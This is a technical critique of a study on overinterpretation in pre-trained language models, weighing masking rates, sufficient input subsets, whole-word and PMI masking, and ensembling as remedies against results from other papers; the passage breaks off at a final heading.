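XLNet almost certainly read complete sentences when Li and colleagues tested it on CoLA. They report a score of 0.70 for XLNet at 80% masking, slightly higher than at 15%. Deleting the verbs from the test sentences reduced RoBERTa's score almost to zero, as expected, because most sentences become ungrammatical without their verbs. Hiding 80% of a sentence at random would leave even less to judge its grammar by. Li and colleagues never say that the sentences were complete, however, and elsewhere they describe the models as making decisions from the 20% that remained.

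### What a masking rate means for GPT

It's also unclear what Li's team changed in GPT, since ordinary left-to-right pre-training has no masking rate. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats such training as a special case of masking in which everything to the right is hidden. At position i in a text of n tokens, the hidden share, counting the token to be predicted, is

(n − i + 1) / n

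When a left-to-right language model processes a sequence of n tokens, the share of tokens hidden from it (its masking rate) falls from 100% when it predicts the first token to 1/n when it predicts the last, and averages just over half. The model predicts every token, so its prediction rate is 100%. Setting the masking rate to 15%, 40% or 80% would require changing the training method.

Researchers can add masking to left-to-right training. The method in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) hides a random set of earlier tokens at each training step, varies the masking rate as training proceeds, and hides no tokens once the model is in use. Li and colleagues may have done something similar, or they may have masked the task sentences instead. They don't define the masking, and the two choices would call for different conclusions.

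XLNet raises the same problem because it predicts tokens one after another in a shuffled order. The closest thing to a masking rate would be the share of tokens it predicts, but the paper doesn't explain whether the percentages refer to that share.

### Scores on sufficient input subsets

XLNet averaged 0.848 after training on sufficient input subsets (SIS), about four points below the 15% version. A high score is partly a result of how the subsets are chosen, because the search keeps only those that preserve a model's prediction. The same was true of Carter and colleagues' selected pixels. The score is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem, even though the subsets are supposed to contain very little text.

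Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 complete sentences, and the search finds a subset of each sentence that leads to the same answer. The classifier will also correctly classify 900 of the 1,000 subsets, whether or not they mean anything to people. If the search succeeds only where the classifier is confident, accuracy could be higher on the subsets than on complete sentences, because confident answers are more often correct.

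Training a new model on the subsets removes this guarantee, but Jethani and colleagues showed that the choice of words can still reveal the first model's prediction. A fair comparison would use random subsets of the same length, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

STS-B has the same problem as code search, since its answer is a degree of similarity, not a class. If the search used the similarity score, it could find subsets only for pairs that the model scored as similar. If the team used SIS in pre-training, as the heading of its table implies, it is also unclear what decision the subsets preserved, since ordinary pre-training text has no labels.

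### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could vary the masking separately in pre-training and fine-tuning. They would pre-train copies of one model from scratch with 15%, 40% and 80% of tokens masked, then fine-tune one version of each copy on complete sentences only and another on a mixture of complete and masked sentences. Finally, they would measure every version's accuracy and confidence on sentences with none, 40%, 80% and all of their tokens masked.

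Fine-tuning uses both complete and masked text because masked sentences are unfamiliar to an ordinary model. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that masking two salient tokens in a short film review can produce internal representations far from anything in the training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) addresses this by leaving half of each training batch complete and masking the other half at random rates from 0% to 100%. This caused no loss of accuracy on complete text. The fully masked test would show how well each model can guess without seeing any words.

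If heavy masking in pre-training only teaches useful representations, all three copies should do well on complete sentences and much worse when most of the words are missing. If the remaining words are ordinary evidence, accuracy should fall more slowly, and people given the same fragments should also do well. Overinterpretation in the strict sense would require the models to give confident, correct answers from fragments that people can't use.

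To test what the model relies on in a complete sentence, the researchers would also need to change a salient word and nothing else, for example by replacing "awful" with "wonderful" in a review. A model that ignored salient features would give the same answer for both versions, whatever its masking rate in pre-training.

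## Whole-word masking as a remedy

Li and colleagues propose whole-word masking and ensembling to reduce overinterpretation. Whole-word masking hides all the subword tokens of a word together instead of choosing tokens independently. Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) report in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* that Google had released English BERT models pre-trained this way by mid-2019. Other researchers have found that the method sometimes makes models slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues' own scores contain no evidence that whole-word masking makes a model rely less on meaningless input.

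### A split word and a split identifier

*Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "undeniably", which BERT's tokeniser splits into "un", "deni" and "ably". If independent masking hides only "ably" in "She is undeniably brilliant", the model can fill the gap from "un" and "deni" without reading the rest of the sentence. Whole-word masking hides all three pieces, so the model has to use "She is" and "brilliant".

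At low masking rates, independent masking seldom hides every piece of a multi-piece word. If it has hidden one piece of a three-piece word, the probability that it has also hidden the other two is the square of the masking rate. That is about 2% at a rate of 15%, 16% at 40% and 64% at 80%. Independent and whole-word masking therefore differ most at low rates and are much more alike at 80%, the rate on which Li and colleagues base their most striking claims.

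A tokenizer may split an identifier such as "readNextLine" into "read", "Next" and "Line", and "Next" is then easy to guess from its neighbours. Whole-word masking prevents this by hiding all three pieces together. However, programs usually mention a name several times, so the model can often copy the hidden name from another line.

### Spans and strongly associated words

The same thing happens between words. Wettig and colleagues give the example of a blank followed by "Kong", which a model can fill with "Hong" without any more context. In *SpanBERT*, Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019) make the same point about "Denver" when the next word is "Broncos". To address this, they masked runs of consecutive whole words. They chose the length of each run at random, favouring short ones, with a maximum of ten words and an average of 3.8.

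A random run often cuts a phrase in half or includes unrelated neighbours. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *PMI-Masking*, instead looked for phrases whose words predict each other. They started from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for two words is

PMI(w₁w₂) = log [ p(w₁w₂) / (p(w₁) p(w₂)) ]

This compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if the words were independent. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" each make up one word in 10,000. By chance, they would appear side by side once in 100 million pairs. If they actually appear together 9 times in 100,000 pairs, the ratio inside the logarithm is 9,000.

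Ranking pairs by frequency alone would miss many of these. In Levine's corpus, "book is" occurs 34,772 times and "boolean algebra" only 849 times, but PMI ranks "boolean algebra" around 16,000th and "book is" around 760,000th.

Longer phrases need an extra condition, because "Kuala Lumpur is" would score highly just for containing "Kuala Lumpur". Levine's team considered every way of cutting a phrase into shorter pieces and kept the lowest score:

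PMIₙ(w₁…wₙ) = min over σ of log [ p(w₁…wₙ) / ∏ p(s) ]

Here σ is one way of cutting the phrase, and the product runs over its pieces s. "Kuala Lumpur is" splits easily into "Kuala Lumpur" and "is", so it fell from about 43,000th place among three-word phrases to 1.6 millionth. "Editor in chief" rose from 210,000th to 33,000th. The team then masked the 800,000 highest-ranked phrases of two to five words as single units, and used whole-word masking for everything else. About half the tokens in the corpus belonged to one of these phrases.

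### Li and colleagues' scores on one task

Li and colleagues tested whole-word masking on QNLI alone, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. They did not try it on code search, code summarisation or bug reports. The last row gives XLNet's scores with ordinary masking for comparison:

| Model | 15% masked | 40% masked | 80% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, whole-word | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
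| BERT, whole-word | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| XLNet, whole-word | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| XLNet, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Li and colleagues treat stable accuracy as the sign of overinterpretation, so a successful remedy should make accuracy fall more steeply as input is removed. But with whole-word masking, GPT and BERT each score two points higher with 80% of the input removed than with 15% removed. XLNet loses four points with whole-word masking and three with ordinary masking, a difference too small to mean much without error margins. All three models would still count as overinterpreting by this measure.

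XLNet also scores two to four points lower with whole-word masking at every rate. This could mean that the model lost access to a spurious cue, which would be a good sign, or that the training run was slightly worse. The gap is largest at 80%, which doesn't suggest a lost cue, because visible word fragments should matter most at 15%, where the two strategies differ most.

The team probably masked text only in pre-training, in which case neither strategy's scores measure overinterpretation. It is unclear what the team masked for GPT, both here and in its other tests.

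The researchers could have measured the effect more directly by comparing the size of sufficient input subsets under the two strategies, as they did for ensembling, or the models' confidence on masked sentences. They report neither comparison for whole-word masking. They asked five developers about a masked query, but report no such test for whole-word masking specifically.

### More readable leftovers

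Li and colleagues expect whole-word masking to make masked text more readable, with fewer meaningless fragments, because it keeps each remaining word intact. They cite the QNLI scores in support, but those scores don't measure readability.

The argument still has some merit, because a developer can learn more from "read" and "line" than from "red" and "lin". Overinterpretation in the strict sense also requires that people can't use the remaining input, so a confident prediction from intact, informative words wouldn't qualify.

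However, whole-word masking makes the input easier to understand without necessarily improving the model. Suppose a search model finds the right code from "lin" because of an accidental pattern in its dataset. If a tester gives it "line" instead, a person can understand the input, but the pattern is still in the dataset and the model may still be using it, and the test is now less likely to expose the fault.

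Masking whole words can also leave a reader with less information. Most people can guess "undeniably", or something close to it, if only the middle is missing, but if the whole word is missing, "She is … brilliant" could just as well have been "She is hardly brilliant". Whole-word masking makes pre-training harder because it removes such clues, and people lose them too. At the same masking rate, it leaves about as many tokens visible overall, so readers may make up for this loss elsewhere in the text. Only a test with human readers could show which effect is larger.

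Neither effect can be large in ordinary English, because the two masking strategies differ only on words that are split into several tokens. With a standard vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, Levine and colleagues counted an average of 1.08 tokens per word, so at most about 8 words in 100 were split.

### Accuracy in independent comparisons

To see how much split words matter, Levine and colleagues shrank BERT's vocabulary, which forced the tokeniser to split more of them. They then compared the two strategies on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test that includes questions with no answer in the passage. The scores are F1:

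| Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Independent masking | Whole-word masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

The advantage of whole-word masking grows from 0.4 points to 4.8. A smaller vocabulary also means fewer words fit into the model's 512-token input, but this affected both strategies. The experiment is good evidence that visible fragments make pre-training less useful, and that with a normal vocabulary the harm is slight.

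Joshi and colleagues compared masking strategies on a larger BERT model while keeping everything else the same. Coreference, in the table, means working out which expressions refer to the same thing:

| What is masked | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Coreference | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 83.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| Whole words | 84.3 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 86.3 | 92.8 |
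| Random spans | 85.4 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 87.0 | 93.3 |

Whole-word masking slightly improved results on question answering and slightly worsened them on coreference and MNLI. On QNLI, the task Li and colleagues chose, it added 0.3 points. Masking random spans did better on most tasks, and masking named entities or noun phrases did not consistently improve on that.

The original paper, *BERT* (2018), describes fine-tuning as "surprisingly robust to different masking strategies". The strategies it compares differ only in what replaces a chosen token (the mask symbol, a random token or the original one). They all choose tokens the same way, so the comparison does not test whole-word masking.

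Chinese is a harder test, because BERT treats each Chinese character as a token and many words have two or more characters. Cui and colleagues compared Google's Chinese BERT with a whole-word version on eight datasets. Over ten runs, the average gain in test score was between zero and half a point. On a "challenge" set of harder reading-comprehension questions, F1 rose from 41.3 to 43.9. However, Cui's team built the whole-word version by training Google's finished model for another 200,000 steps. The original had no extra training, so the additional steps could explain some or all of the gain.

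Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by training each model from scratch on the same 80 billion characters. Whole-word masking scored higher than single-character masking on all six downstream tasks, with an average of 70.8 against 68.7. About half of that difference came from one keyword task. When they started from existing BERT or RoBERTa weights instead, the averages were within 0.3 points, and they concluded that the strategies perform comparably.

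Bai's *Tiny-Scale Chinese BERT Pretraining* (October 2026) compared the two masking strategies in much smaller models, with 8.7 million weights. The whole-word model filled in 11 of 50 blanks correctly, compared with 8 for ordinary masking, but it recognised the grammatical sentence in 17 of 25 pairs, compared with 19. Its representations of the same character in different contexts were also more alike, which suggests that it used the context less. These differences could easily be due to chance, because there was one training run per strategy and there were so few test items. Bai also did not fine-tune the models on any task.

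Bai's largest reported gain is in perplexity, which fell from 2.10 to 1.27. But the final training losses, about 4.9 and 4.3 per hidden token, correspond to perplexities of roughly 134 and 74. Bai calculated the reported perplexities over whole sequences, so they probably reflect mostly tokens that the model could see. Perplexity is also a poor guide here. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with PMI masking had the worst single-token perplexity (21.85, against 2.96 for independent masking) but did best on the tasks.

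### Masking more instead of masking phrases

After a million training steps, PMI masking scored 81.4 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 80.3 for random spans and 79.6 for independent masking. It matched the final score of random spans in about half the training time. When Levine's team trained for 2.4 million steps on the same text, PMI masking's lead over random spans shrank to 0.6 points. Adding more text improved its results relative to random spans on all three of the team's benchmarks.

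All these comparisons held the masking rate at 15%. When Wettig and colleagues let each strategy use its own best rate, independent masking did about as well as span or PMI masking, and sometimes better. Raising the independent masking rate from 15% to 40% made it eight times as likely to hide a whole PMI phrase, about as often as PMI masking does at 15%. This is consistent with the expected increase for a two-token phrase, where the chance of hiding both tokens rises by a factor of (0.40/0.15)², or about 7.

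Wettig's team did not include whole-word masking in this comparison. But a higher masking rate also makes it more likely that both pieces of a two-piece word are masked, so it should bring some of the same benefit. If so, the special strategies help largely because they give the model harder problems, which a developer can also do by masking more. Whole-word masking would then be an odd remedy for overinterpretation, since Li and colleagues present high masking rates as evidence of it.

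### Hiding every use of a name

When whole-word masking hides an identifier in code, a model can often copy the name from another line. *DOBF* (Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by replacing every use of an identifier with the same placeholder and training a model to recover the original names. In one example, a search algorithm stores items in a list and removes the first one with `pop(0)`, from which the model has to infer that the list is a queue. If the code used `pop()`, which removes the last item, the model would name the list "stack" instead.

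They then fine-tuned the models for code search and summarisation. "Denoising" in the table means restoring code after removing and shuffling some of its tokens:

| Pre-training | Code search (MRR) | Java summaries (BLEU) | Python summaries (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 16.58 | 16.43 |
| Masked tokens | 0.308 | 18.59 | 17.95 |
| Masked tokens, then hidden names | 0.383 | 19.05 | 18.24 |
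| Masked tokens, then denoising | 0.380 | 19.19 | 18.28 |
| Hidden names only | 0.272 | 18.19 | 17.51 |

Adding the hidden-name task improved code search by almost a quarter. But denoising did nearly as well without systematically hiding names, and training on hidden names alone did worse than training on masked tokens alone. The gain may therefore come as much from a second round of training as from hiding names. Combining hidden names with denoising gave the best search score, 0.397, so the model probably learns somewhat different things from the two tasks.

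Another of their experiments is closer to the question of reliance. They varied how many names they hid in training, then measured how many hidden names each model recovered exactly:

| Names hidden in training | One name hidden at test | All names hidden at test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 56.3% | 0.4% |
| Each with probability 0.5 | 61.1% | 41.8% |
| All | 18.1% | 45.6% |

How well a model does without names clearly depends on what was hidden from it in training. The 0.4% exaggerates this effect, because a model trained to supply only one name may not produce a full list. Even so, the model in the middle row recovered two-fifths of the names from the structure of the code and the few names that remained, such as those of library functions.

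These figures describe the models before fine-tuning. Roziere's team did not test the finished search and summarisation models on renamed code, and fine-tuning on ordinary code could have made them depend on names again. Running CLARC's renaming test on those models would show whether the ability survived fine-tuning. A smaller drop in performance would mean greater robustness but not less overinterpretation, because a descriptive name is a salient feature.

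### Which cues the remedy removes

Levine and colleagues call visible word fragments "shortcuts", a term that other researchers use for spurious correlations in a dataset. The link between "un", "deni" and "ably" makes the pre-training task too easy, but it is not spurious, because it holds throughout English and a person filling the gap would use it too.

The cues behind overinterpretation usually come from the labelled data. In Niven and Kao's argument task, for instance, "not" appeared more often in the correct statement. Whole-word masking treats "not" the same way ordinary masking does, because the word is normally a single token. Pre-training text also has no task labels, so masking it can't teach a model that "not" is irrelevant to a later task. Fine-tuning on the biased data would still teach the model to rely on the cue.

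Models tend to use whichever cues are easiest to learn, so whole-word masking might also help indirectly, if better pre-training makes relevant features easier to learn than spurious ones. Higher accuracy on an ordinary test set can't confirm this, because the spurious cues work there too. Cui's challenge set doesn't help much either, since a question can be difficult without any particular cue pointing to the wrong answer.

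Dai and colleagues do show that the masking strategy affects which evidence a model uses. They gave their Chinese models sentences by learners of the language and asked them to insert missing characters. One writer had left out the second character of the word for "important", which changed "the most important factor" into "the heaviest factor". The table gives the percentage of characters for which the model's first choice was correct:

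| Characters missing | Single-character masking | Whole-word masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 77.2 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| Two | 36.7 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Three or more | 13.3 | 19.3 | 20.6 |

The whole-word model did much worse when one character was missing and better when several were. Dai's team suggest that it had lost the association between the characters of a word, since it never had to predict one from the other in training. Whole-word masking had thus made the model less able to use a local clue, but the clue was legitimate in this task, and the model scored 20 points lower without it.

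Researchers could test whether whole-word masking also reduces reliance on spurious cues by pre-training two models that differ only in masking strategy, fine-tuning both on Niven and Kao's original data, and testing them on the balanced version. Single-word cues no longer help on that version, and BERT did little better than guessing on it. If the whole-word model clearly beat the other on the balanced version, that would be the first good evidence for the remedy. Equal scores near 50% would show that whole-word masking had not reduced the reliance on cues.

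## Ensembling as a remedy

As a second remedy, Li and colleagues propose ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their outputs. Carter and colleagues had already recommended it for image classifiers, along with input dropout. Ensembling makes image classifiers more accurate and enlarges the fragments they need for a confident prediction. But larger fragments can still be meaningless, and an ensemble relies on any cue that all its models use.

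### Five networks averaged

Carter's team trained five networks of each design (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16) from different random starting weights. They made one ensemble per design and a fourth ensemble from all 15 networks. Each ensemble averaged its members' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

Input dropout needs only one network. It sets each pixel to zero with probability 0.2, in training and again at test time, which the team hoped would disrupt spurious signals. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, on CIFAR-10.1 (2,000 newer pictures collected in a similar way) and on the corrupted pictures of CIFAR-10-C:

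| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.17% | 88.89% | 75.08% |
| Five networks averaged | 96.07% | 90.30% | 77.00% |
| One network with input dropout | 94.15% | 86.28% | 80.35% |

Averaging helps on all three sets. Dropout helps much more than averaging on corrupted images but does worse than the ordinary network on the other two sets, and the same pattern holds for ResNet20 and VGG16. Dropout's advantage may come mostly from training on damaged images, since some of the corruptions add noise, which looks a lot like randomly missing pixels.

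Both methods also enlarged the sufficient input subsets (SIS), which Carter and colleagues took as evidence that the methods reduce overinterpretation. The comparison isn't quite fair for dropout, because the SIS search masks pixels by setting them to zero, and only the network trained with dropout was trained on inputs with such gaps.

### Subsets that don't transfer

The team attributes the ensemble result to different networks relying on different signals. One ResNet18 was 94.8% accurate on the 5% of pixels it had selected. On those same pixels, without retraining, a second ResNet18 was only 25.8% accurate, a VGG16 27.5% and a ResNet20 29.2%. If a subset of pixels produces high confidence in one member but not in the other four, the ensemble's average confidence will stay low until the subset includes signals that several members rely on. In the published examples, the ensemble's subsets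 do include pixels from its members' subsets.

The explanation is plausible, but the transfer test used pictures with 95% of their pixels missing. Networks trained on whole pictures may react to such inputs in arbitrary and different ways, even if they use much the same evidence in whole pictures. Carter and colleagues also argue that the fragments "did not contain model-specific features", because networks of other designs could learn to classify them. Both claims can be true if a picture contains many usable patterns and each network picks up a few. One could check this by erasing one network's pixel subset from otherwise complete pictures and measuring how much confidence the other networks lose.

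### Two meaningless cues

A small example shows what averaging can do to a sufficient subset. Suppose two sentiment classifiers both rate a review as positive based on a meaningless cue. One adds 2.4 to its logit for a full stop, and the other adds 2.4 for a capital letter at the start. Each is 0.92 confident when its cue is present, so at a threshold of 0.9, that cue alone is its sufficient subset.

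Averaging reduces the weight on each cue to 1.2, which makes the ensemble identical to a single classifier with those weights. Either cue alone now gives a confidence of 0.77, and the two together give 0.92. The sufficient subset has doubled in size but still contains nothing a person would accept as evidence.

The result is better if the classifiers also share some real evidence. Suppose both also give "great" a weight of 1.5. Averaging leaves that weight at 1.5, because both members have it, but still halves the weight of each meaningless cue:

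| What the two classifiers use | Subset for one classifier | Subset for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Different cues | Its own cue (0.92) | Full stop and capital letter (0.92) |
| Different cues, and "great" | Its own cue (0.92) | "Great" and one cue (0.94) |
| The same full stop, and "great" | Full stop (0.92) | Full stop (0.92) |

Averaging brought a salient word into the subset in the second row but didn't help in the third. It weakens whatever the ensemble members don't share, so whether it helps depends on whether they share the salient evidence or the spurious cue.

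The first two rows also show a problem with using subset size as the measure. Both ensembles need two features, but only one of them needs a word that describes the restaurant.

### Are larger subsets more meaningful?

Carter and colleagues reply that their volunteers classified larger subsets more accurately, and that the share of visible pixels explained most of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.94). A model with larger sufficient subsets therefore presumably overinterprets less.

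That is reasonable for large differences in size, but ResNet18's subsets averaged 2.5% of the picture, half the smallest share the volunteers saw. If ensembling doubled them to 5%, people would still correctly classify only about one picture in five. The volunteers also saw only subsets chosen for single networks. Showing them an ensemble's subsets alongside those of its members would have tested the claim directly.

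Calibration is a more serious difficulty, because rescaling a network's confidence can itself enlarge its subsets. Carter's team recalibrated its networks by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. In the classifier that gives 2.4 to the full stop and 1.5 to "great", dividing both weights by 1.5 reduces the confidence from the full stop alone to 0.83. The subset then has to include "great" as well, which brings confidence to 0.93. The subset has doubled in size and gained a salient word, but the classifier's reliance on the full stop relative to "great" is unchanged.

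The real networks' subsets also grew after recalibration. Part of this growth may come from averaging over a different set of images, because the number that ResNet18 classified with at least 0.99 confidence fell from 8,596 to 5,934.

An ensemble tends to be less confident than its members for a similar reason. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues give an exact formula in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) for ensembles that average probabilities:

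U(average) = Var + mean of the members' U

Here U is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, and Var measures how much the members disagree. The ensemble is therefore more uncertain than its average member whenever they disagree. Carter's ensembles average logits, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the two-cue example shows the same effect. Members that react differently to fragments will almost inevitably lower the ensemble's confidence and increase its subset size.

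When Carter and colleagues compared subset sizes for correct and incorrect predictions, they declined to draw conclusions across models because the models were uncalibrated. Yet their case for ensembling relies on comparing uncalibrated models. Their calibrated results cover one network of each design and no ensemble, so it isn't clear how much of the growth in subset size would remain after recalibration.

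### One figure for language models

Li and colleagues devote one paragraph and one figure to ensembling. The figure, for MNLI, has the number of characters in the subset on one axis and "the MNLI", presumably the score, on the other. They write that ensembling raised accuracy and enlarged the subsets. They don't say which models they combined, how many they used or how they combined the outputs, and they give no table of accuracies. They report no ensemble for code search, code summarisation or duplicate bug reports, the tasks the paper is about.

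Their explanation, in almost the same words Carter's team used for images, is that a subset for one model is rarely a subset for another. They give no transfer figures to support this, and earlier work on text suggests otherwise, since the fragments that Feng's and Longpre's teams found transferred to other networks. Those tests required only the same answer, not high confidence, and SNLI, the task in Feng's test, has just three possible answers. Even so, text fragments seem to transfer far better than Carter's pixels did, so there is less reason to expect an ensemble of language models to need several independent signals.

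Li and colleagues write that both of their remedies "enrich the input dataset". But averaging models doesn't change the dataset, so every model in the ensemble can still learn any spurious correlation in it.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Researchers can measure whether language models rely on the same cues. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

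The models were nearly interchangeable on ordinary MNLI examples. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 models misclassified the same 526 of the 9,815 examples, so no vote among them could correct those errors.

The team then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but often the hypothesis doesn't follow. The overlap takes three forms. The shared words may be rearranged, as in "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". They may form an unbroken run, as in "The doctor near the actor danced", which doesn't imply "The actor danced". Or they may form a complete clause, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply "The artist slept".

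McCoy and colleagues didn't test an ensemble, but their averages limit what a majority vote could achieve. For the majority to be right about an example, at least half the models must be right about it. The share of such examples therefore can't be more than twice the models' average accuracy:

| Trap | Worst model | Best model | Average | Limit for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged words | 5% | 55% | 28% | 56% |
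| Unbroken run | 1% | 14% | 5% | 10% |
| Complete clause | 3% | 24% | 13% | 26% |

On two of the three traps, a vote among all 100 models would score far below the 50% expected from guessing. An ensemble that averages logits could do better than a vote only if the few models with the right answer were much more confident than the rest.

The models differed substantially only on sentences with rearranged words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the same 100 models fall into two groups. One group makes some use of sentence structure, while the other treats a sentence more or less as a bag of words. The groups also occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights. An ensemble drawn mostly from the second group would also fail on rearranged words, and a developer couldn't tell the groups apart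 by their ordinary test scores.

Combining models of different designs may give an ensemble more variety. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa rely on ten surface patterns in MNLI, such as word overlap and negation. Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to remove each pattern from sentence pairs while keeping their meaning, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, so they shared at least five. RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. An ensemble of the two would rely less on those patterns but would still rely on the shared ones.

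Averaging predictions can fail to help when all the networks in an ensemble rely on the same cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments with small networks trained on two kinds of artificial data. In the first, many features were equally simple and equally reliable. Different networks relied on different features, and averaging ten networks improved test accuracy by about 20%. In the second, one very simple feature was unreliable, and the others were perfectly reliable but more complex. Every network relied on the simple feature and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75% with three, five or ten networks.

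### When the members differ

The best argument for ensembling comes from cases where members use different spurious cues. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, illustrate it with dogs, cows and camels. In the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One network uses shape and background, the other shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

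| Network | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of two networks' outputs can be right even when both networks are wrong. Lin and colleagues found many such cases in real photographs with a related method, which averages the weights of a pre-trained network and its fine-tuned version instead of their outputs. The average still uses all the spurious cues, but each has too little influence to determine the prediction when the cues disagree. If background and fur both wrongly suggested "cow", the average would be wrong too, and Lin and colleagues accept that ensembles may still fail in the worst case.

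Each network's confidence also affects the average. If the second network's scores were three times as large, the averages would be 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, and the ensemble would classify the dog as a camel. Lin and colleagues encountered this problem in practice because fine-tuned networks were overconfident on unfamiliar pictures. Fine-tuning with methods that prevent overconfidence raised average accuracy by about 1.9 points on five variants of ImageNet.

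It's less clear that an ordinary ensemble does anything a better single network wouldn't. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles of four image classifiers with a large collection of single networks. For single networks, accuracy on ordinary test pictures closely predicts accuracy on pictures from a different source. The ensembles followed the same trend, including those that mixed network designs. In one comparison, four averaged ResNet18s and a single wider network performed equally well overall and improved on largely the same pictures (a correlation of 0.81).

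Carter's figures look similar. Averaging ResNet18s added 0.9 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and 1.9 on corrupted ones. Moving from a single ResNet20 to the larger ResNet18 added 2.65 and 5.64 points. In both cases, the gain on corrupted pictures was about 2.1 times the gain on ordinary ones. (VGG16 is an exception, as it does better on corrupted pictures than its ordinary accuracy would suggest.) The ensemble's gain on corrupted pictures is therefore not evidence that it stopped relying on spurious signals, since it may just be a better classifier of the same kind.

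Developers can also force the ensemble's members to differ. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained each new network on features that the earlier ones had not used, and the resulting ensemble was much more robust to random noise. This keeps the members from all relying on the same cue, but the procedure does not favour salient features, so if one network relies on the full stop, the next could rely on the capital letter.

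### Training beside a model of the cue

A different use of ensembles targets the cue itself. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that can use only a known spurious cue. They then train the main model in an ensemble with it, and throw the simple model away before testing. In the basic version, the ensemble multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1:

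p̂ ∝ p × b

Here p is the main model's probability for a class and b is the cue model's. If there are two classes and the cue model gives the correct one 0.9, the ensemble also gives it 0.9 even when the main model gives it 0.5, so the main model gains little by learning the cue. If the cue is misleading and b is 0.1 for the correct class, the main model has to give that class 0.988 to bring the ensemble to 0.9. Training therefore pushes the main model towards evidence that works where the cue fails.

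One of their experiments comes very close to overinterpretation in the strict sense. They put a 0, 1 or 2 in front of each MNLI hypothesis, chosen to match the correct label 80% of the time. The number has no meaning for a reader, but it predicts the answer. At test time the number either kept this link or was random:

| How the model was trained | Number predicts the label | Random number | Loss |
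|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 86.49% | 69.36% | 17.1 points |
| With the cue model | 81.32% | 76.27% | 5.1 points |
| With the cue model, adjustable version | 77.65% | 76.77% | 0.9 points |
| On random numbers | 78.94% | 78.94% | None |

In the adjustable version, the main model learns how much weight to give the cue model on each example, and a penalty keeps that weight from falling to zero. The loss in the last column measures how much the model relies on the number, and this version removed nearly all of that loss. But the main model was a recurrent network, not a pre-trained one. Clark and colleagues also used the test set to choose the strength of the penalty, which may make the adjustable version look better than it is.

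With BERT and a natural cue, the gains were smaller. On HANS, ensembling with a cue model based on shared words raised accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. Giving less weight to training examples that the cue model got right did slightly better on HANS, at 69.2%, without an ensemble. On a version of SQuAD with distracting sentences, the adjustable method raised a reading-comprehension model's F1 from 42.5 to 51.8 but lowered it on ordinary questions from 80.6 to 75.9. An effective remedy can be expected to lower scores somewhat on ordinary data, because the cue was helping there.

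This approach requires someone to know the cue in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a small, weak language model as the cue model, on the assumption that it will learn mostly shortcuts. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, BERT's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 35.7% when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, and from 17.8% to 53.5% when it was a complete clause from the premise. Part of this gain came from BERT answering "doesn't follow" more often, since accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis does follow dropped from about 99% to 86%. Averaging accuracy over the two kinds of pair removes that effect and leaves gains of about 6 and 11 points.

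### Averaging over edited inputs

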